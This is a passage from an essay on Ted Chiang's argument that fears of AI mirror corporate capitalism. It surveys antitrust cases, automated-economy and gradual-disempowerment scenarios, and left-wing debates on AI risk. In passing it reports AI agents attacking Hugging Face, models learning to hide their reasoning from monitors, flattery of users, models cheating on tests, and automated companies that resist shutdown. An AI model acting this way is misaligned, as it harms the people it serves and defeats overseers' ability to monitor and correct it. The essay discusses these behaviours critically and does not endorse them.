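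The remedies were much milder than the findings. In September 2025 the judge in the search case refused to ban Google's payments to companies like Apple, partly because he thought AI might threaten Google's monopoly anyway. In an opinion made public a year later, the judge in the advertising case refused to make Google sell any of its advertising businesses. According to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*, she instead imposed many restrictions on how Google can favour itself over rivals.

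The government has had even less success against Facebook's owner, Meta. It lost a case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), has asked an appeals court to reinstate the lawsuit. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government has lost all three of its attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

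Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, considers the outcome a whimper, and it disappointed people who wanted Google broken up. But Google is a poor match for the machine in Chiang's essay, whose makers want to switch it off and can't. The judges considered breaking up Google and decided against it, and Google has appealed the search ruling.

The cases fit Stross's warning about slow regulators better. The search lawsuit took nearly four years to produce a ruling and another year to produce a remedy. The government then appealed the remedy as too weak, and six years after the lawsuit began, both appeals were still undecided.

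European regulators have had some influence on Meta's business model. Chiang asked why Facebook didn't offer a paid version that had no ads and collected no private information, and answered that the company didn't want to. In November 2023, Meta began selling ad-free subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram in Europe, where regulators and courts had been restricting its use of personal data for advertising. Subscribers got only half of what Chiang had asked for, because Meta promised not to use their data for ads but didn't stop collecting it. Meta made the change under outside pressure, and there is little sign of the awakening that Chiang hoped companies would have on their own.

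### Companies without people

Miles assumed that companies don't use AI, to keep his comparison simple. Scott Alexander had already considered the opposite extreme in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company pursues profit, but it depends on people with other goals.

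The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, because each change is profitable. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys its shares. Eventually its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

Alexander himself raises a serious objection. People started the first companies to sell things to other people, and later companies supply those companies, so the whole system should still serve human customers and investors. It could lose that purpose only by accident. A steel company that wants only mining robots might trade forever with a robot company that wants only steel. Or each company in a long chain of suppliers might want something slightly different from what its customer wants, until the last one is doing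 something useless. Accidental loops do happen on a small scale. Two pricing algorithms once pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Alexander didn't expect a whole economy to end up like this, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory first.

Chiang's argument about regulation holds even if the economy never becomes completely pointless. He found it ironic that people wanted to make AI "friendly" when society had done nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. He suspected that they found friendly AI more fun to think about than regulating industry. But if AI runs the companies, regulating them becomes the same problem as controlling their AI.

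Companies already look for loopholes in the rules, and a superintelligent company would be better at finding them. It might also be hard to shut down. Alexander imagines an automated version of Uber that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a share of the money to anyone who lends it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running. It would also have no employees who might refuse an order or fear prison.

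Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of worry beyond the economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and people will have less power to make them. This could happen without any machine rebelling or any single decision looking disastrous. Voters and shareholders would still have legal ways to slow the process, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies and countries that did so would fall behind their competitors.

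## How critics of AI-safety discourse have used the argument since

Critics of AI-risk writers have kept Chiang's suspicion of technology companies but disagree about the fear of AI itself. In 2017, Chiang thought the fear was sincere but mistaken. A larger group argues that talk of extinction distracts people from AI companies' power and the harm these companies already do. Some socialist writers now argue that the fear is justified and that capitalism causes the danger. Chiang's own later statements are mostly about what employers do with AI, and less about what billionaires imagine.

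### Chiang's later statements

In 2021 the journalist Ezra Klein, on his podcast, asked Chiang whether people should fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI. Chiang answered that most anxieties about technology are really "fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology against us." He added, in the passage Olsen quotes, that technology and capitalism have become so intertwined that they are hard to tell apart.

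This sounds like the 2017 essay, but different people are now afraid. In 2017 they were billionaires, while the "us" of 2021 are the people who would be harmed. An employee who worries that her boss will replace her with software isn't projecting. The new claim is probably true of many people, but it fits AI-risk writers badly because a paperclip maximizer would kill shareholders as well as employees.

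Chiang made his case against the machine separately, in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter," a New Yorker essay on the intelligence explosion that came out at about the same time as the podcast. According to its subtitle, which Locus' *Blinks* (2021) reproduces, the singularity, the point at which self-improving machines surpass humans, "will probably never come."

Two years later, with ChatGPT in wide use, Chiang compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the essay's central passage in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023). Chiang asks readers to imagine a semi-autonomous AI that obeys humans completely and repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions. He writes that many AI researchers dream of building such a system, but that it could still easily do as much harm as McKinsey has, because companies would ask it how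 to cut costs in ways that make people's lives worse.

Unlike the strawberry picker, the obedient AI in the 2023 version of Chiang's argument never misreads a request or resists its owners. The argument no longer depends on whether a clever machine would question its goal, so the objections to his appeal to insight don't affect it.

Chiang also considers building an AI that offers only solutions that are good for society, which he compares to fighting McKinsey by founding a nicer consultancy. Large companies would keep hiring McKinsey, he argues, because its advice does more for shareholder value, and somebody could always build an AI that pursues shareholder value above everything else. A MetaFilter reader had raised much the same problem in 2017.

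*Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* also refers to the paperclip thought experiment, which Chiang had left unnamed six years earlier. He writes that the doomsday scenario is "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class" for the sake of shareholder value, rather than an AI turning the planet into paper clips. In another passage, which the blog post *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey* reproduces, he complains that people confuse technology with capitalism and capitalism with progress, so anyone who criticizes capitalism seems to oppose technology and progress too. He recommends that everyone try to be a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and care more about economic justice than about the private accumulation of capital.

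At least one AI expert shares this priority. Asked in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote that the most pressing current danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways," not an evil AI. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that Chiang treats workers and shareholders as separate people. Many people are both, but a worker with a small pension fund can easily lose more from a layoff than she gains from the rise in the share price.

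By June 2025, when the Technical University of Dresden interviewed Chiang for Erickson's *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), the subject was language, art and generative AI. He returned to the McKinsey essay in October 2026, in a conversation with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. He told Anders that "it is very easy to see how A.I. helps capital against labor" and very hard to see how it helps labor against capital. He also approved of Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI as an ideological project for moving authority away from individuals and towards centralized power. Chiang likes this definition because AI's promoters describe it as just a tool, like a hammer, while insisting that it will transform the world as hammers don't.

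Anders asked how anyone can write stories about thinking machines without adding to the industry's hype. Chiang answered that writers can't control bad readers, and that nobody could write anything so straightforward that Elon Musk would understand it as intended. Chiang has criticized Musk from the start, but by 2026 he was mainly criticizing how real machines are used.

### The fear as a distraction

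Many later critics believe that companies exaggerate a distant danger to hide what they are doing now, an idea Chiang considered and rejected.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list the ways critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies. They say it makes the companies' products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and gives executives a leading role in debates about regulation. It can also encourage rules so burdensome that smaller competitors struggle to follow them, and it moves the conversation away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. Bristow and colleagues point out that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests unintentionally, just by discussing the risk.

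e-flux's *abnormal encephalization in the age of machine learning* comes closer to Chiang, because it also treats the fear as a symptom. On its account, people of all classes imagine minds where there are none, usually to avoid confronting more fundamental political issues, and California's engineers do this with supercomputers. The fear could then be sincere and a distraction at once.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, calls the shift of attention "neither accidental nor benign" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025. He argues that the people building AI make themselves indispensable as humanity's guardians by warning of catastrophe, and that this role requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, algorithms dictate the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and badly paid moderators in the Global South look at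 images of child abuse to train software that filters such images.

O'Sullivan mentions the paperclip maximizer but doesn't cite Chiang, and he gives a different history of the idea. He traces it from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation through Yudkowsky's circle to Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* then became required reading in Silicon Valley. In his account, technologists adopted an existing idea and found it useful, so Scott Alexander's objection that the worry didn't begin in Silicon Valley doesn't apply.

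O'Sullivan's main evidence about motives is the attempt by OpenAI's board to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it "was never about saving humanity." The episode shows that a board can lose to investors and staff, but not that the fears were insincere. Anyone who worries about extinction would find it alarming for the same reason O'Sullivan does.

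El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, likewise calls the fear of extinction an "ideological distraction," in his case from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behavior. He relies on the industry critics Shoshana Zuboff and Meredith Whittaker, and doesn't cite Chiang either. He separates risks people can already observe, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power in four firms, from risks nobody has seen, such as a misaligned superintelligence.

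El Louadi also argues that the machine isn't coming. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reads this as diminishing returns. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, regardless of how their abilities are changing.

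The claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms is easier to test than Chiang's claim that it is projection. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more.

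O'Sullivan could accept this result, since he is writing mostly about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, shifts companies' public statements towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it does these things, it distracts from present harms.

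Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. Attention isn't fixed either, though Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They therefore aren't neutral, but most of their evidence is public.

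Both sides cite President Biden's executive order on AI in support of their arguments. Swoboda and colleagues cite it as proof that politicians still deal with bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that the order mentions these problems but places its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models. He seems to be right about the text, but the order fits his own argument poorly. Those developers are the powerful companies that he says the fear protects from regulation, yet the order made them share safety information with the government.

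Richard Seymour combines the distraction argument with Chiang's belief that the technologists are sincere. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), written for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, he discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed but put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Seymour doesn't doubt their sincerity, but he still calls the result "criti-hype," Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

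Seymour also argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers who speak of its goals are describing regular patterns in its output, and the mistake is to treat these descriptions as causes that can produce new goals, such as staying switched on. This is a fair warning about loose language. But if describing a system as pursuing a goal predicts what it will do next, the prediction can be alarming whether or not the system really has goals. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need an inner life to do so.

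### The fear as justified

A day after Seymour's article, Jacobin published the opposite view in Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips understands why people on the left are suspicious, since the same industry oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to microscopic black holes, came to nothing. Phillips also summarizes *The AI Con*, a 2025 book in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismiss existential risk as a scam and AI as elaborate autocomplete. But Phillips uses the story of the boy who cried wolf to argue that false alarms don't prove there is no danger.

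Both the evidence and the kind of person giving the warning had changed. Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and insisted that the warning was no marketing stunt. Unlike the billionaires in Chiang's essay, Coxon was an employee, and left over the bosses' conduct. Coxon also blamed the race between companies, much as Chiang might have.

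The journalist Garrison Lovely had made this case in Jacobin's cover story for its winter 2024 issue. He described trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable, opposed by civil society groups whose values often clash with profit, and called this conflict capitalism versus humanity. Lovely accepts that companies already behave like superhuman agents that sacrifice everything else to one reward. But he isn't reassured when friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. People already struggle to stop companies from doing risky things, and an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable property on Earth, so he thinks it might be harder to shut down than the New York Stock Exchange.

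The media scholar Nick Couldry goes further in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), which Jacobin published in November. The title echoes Chiang's argument, but Couldry writes that the insiders' fears "were not hype." He bases this on a September blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki expected models to take over their own improvement soon. He also warned that OpenAI was losing its ability to check on models by reading their written reasoning, because they were getting better at controlling what it reveals. Less than a year earlier, El Louadi had found no sign of self-improving AI.

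Couldry thinks that would be reason enough to stop. Pachocki proposed only to pace self-improvement, which he called "the only way to remain at the AI frontier." Couldry sees this reasoning as a symptom of a disease, capitalism. He argues that when companies develop extraordinarily powerful computation almost entirely for economic ends, it is bound to conflict with human life, including its continuation.

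Couldry keeps Chiang's diagnosis but reverses his conclusion. He argues that companies that put growth first will build a machine they can't control, so the fear is accurate. Couldry also has better evidence, because Pachocki gave competition as a reason in writing, whereas Chiang inferred the billionaires' motives from how they ran their businesses.

Couldry reports that three weeks after the blog post, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. This doesn't fit the argument well, because it shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what companies release. But Couldry doubts that companies will show the same judgement when more money is at stake, for instance just before Anthropic goes public at a rumored valuation of $2 trillion.

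### Whether the race is peculiar to capitalism

States also race to develop technology. One reader answered Lovely that the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without any capitalists, and that in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States did. The Soviet Union was no more careful, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the explosion at Chernobyl showed. The reader added that in China the state sets many of the priorities for AI, more for reasons of security and national strength than because of free-market competition. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point when Lovely interviewed him.

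Lovely replied that he was describing the world as it is, where the leading AI laboratories are all companies. A company that replaces its workers with AI can greatly increase its profits. A government would gain growth and military power, but it also has to consider stability and its own popularity. The risk of extinction is an externality, a cost that falls on third parties, and Lovely expects governments to take on such costs more readily than companies do.

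Another reader gave a more specific explanation of how capitalism speeds up AI. AI progress depends on huge numbers of computer chips, and private owners have a strong incentive to buy them because they keep the returns. Officials in a planned economy could decide to spend a fifth of national income on chips, but they wouldn't get rich from it. The first reader accepted that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but denied that the effect is large enough to make economic systems the main thing to worry about.

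Lovely's answer works better for ordinary governments in peacetime than for rivals in an arms race. The Soviet state ran weapons programs that endangered the people it governed, so in principle it had every reason to take that danger into account. But the objection shows only that replacing capitalism wouldn't be enough to end the race, and a company under less commercial pressure might still take more care.

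Couldry seems to anticipate the problem, because he counts national economic competition among the ends that lead AI astray. That makes his claim harder to refute but less informative. If rivalry between states is part of the cause, then the cause is competition, and Bristow and colleagues found that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both already blame competitive pressure.

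Schneier, who had recommended Chiang's McKinsey essay in 2023, later tried to separate the problems of AI from those of capitalism. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, quote Chiang's remark from the Klein interview and conclude from it that what matters is who controls the technology and how they could use it against people. They imagine an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time to listen to each patient, or could lead the practice's managers to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. The first outcome would also be an example of AI helping labor, which Chiang found very hard to see.

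Sanders and Schneier use China differently from Lovely's critic. They note that Chinese developers, working under another political system, are producing smaller and cheaper models and giving them away. Their favorite example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data, using public computers and hydropower. Apertus shows that AI development doesn't have to serve private profit, but it offers much less evidence about whether a public laboratory would be careful while racing to build the most powerful system in the world.

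Their distinction between the two kinds of problem is also hard to maintain. They class a model's habit of flattering its users as technological, but then explain that developers choose to train models that please people, which is a matter of incentives, as Chiang would expect. Still, the distinction helps with the cases that worry AI-risk writers most. If a model cheats on its tests when nobody wants it to, a public owner has to fix the same fault as a private one, though it may have more time.
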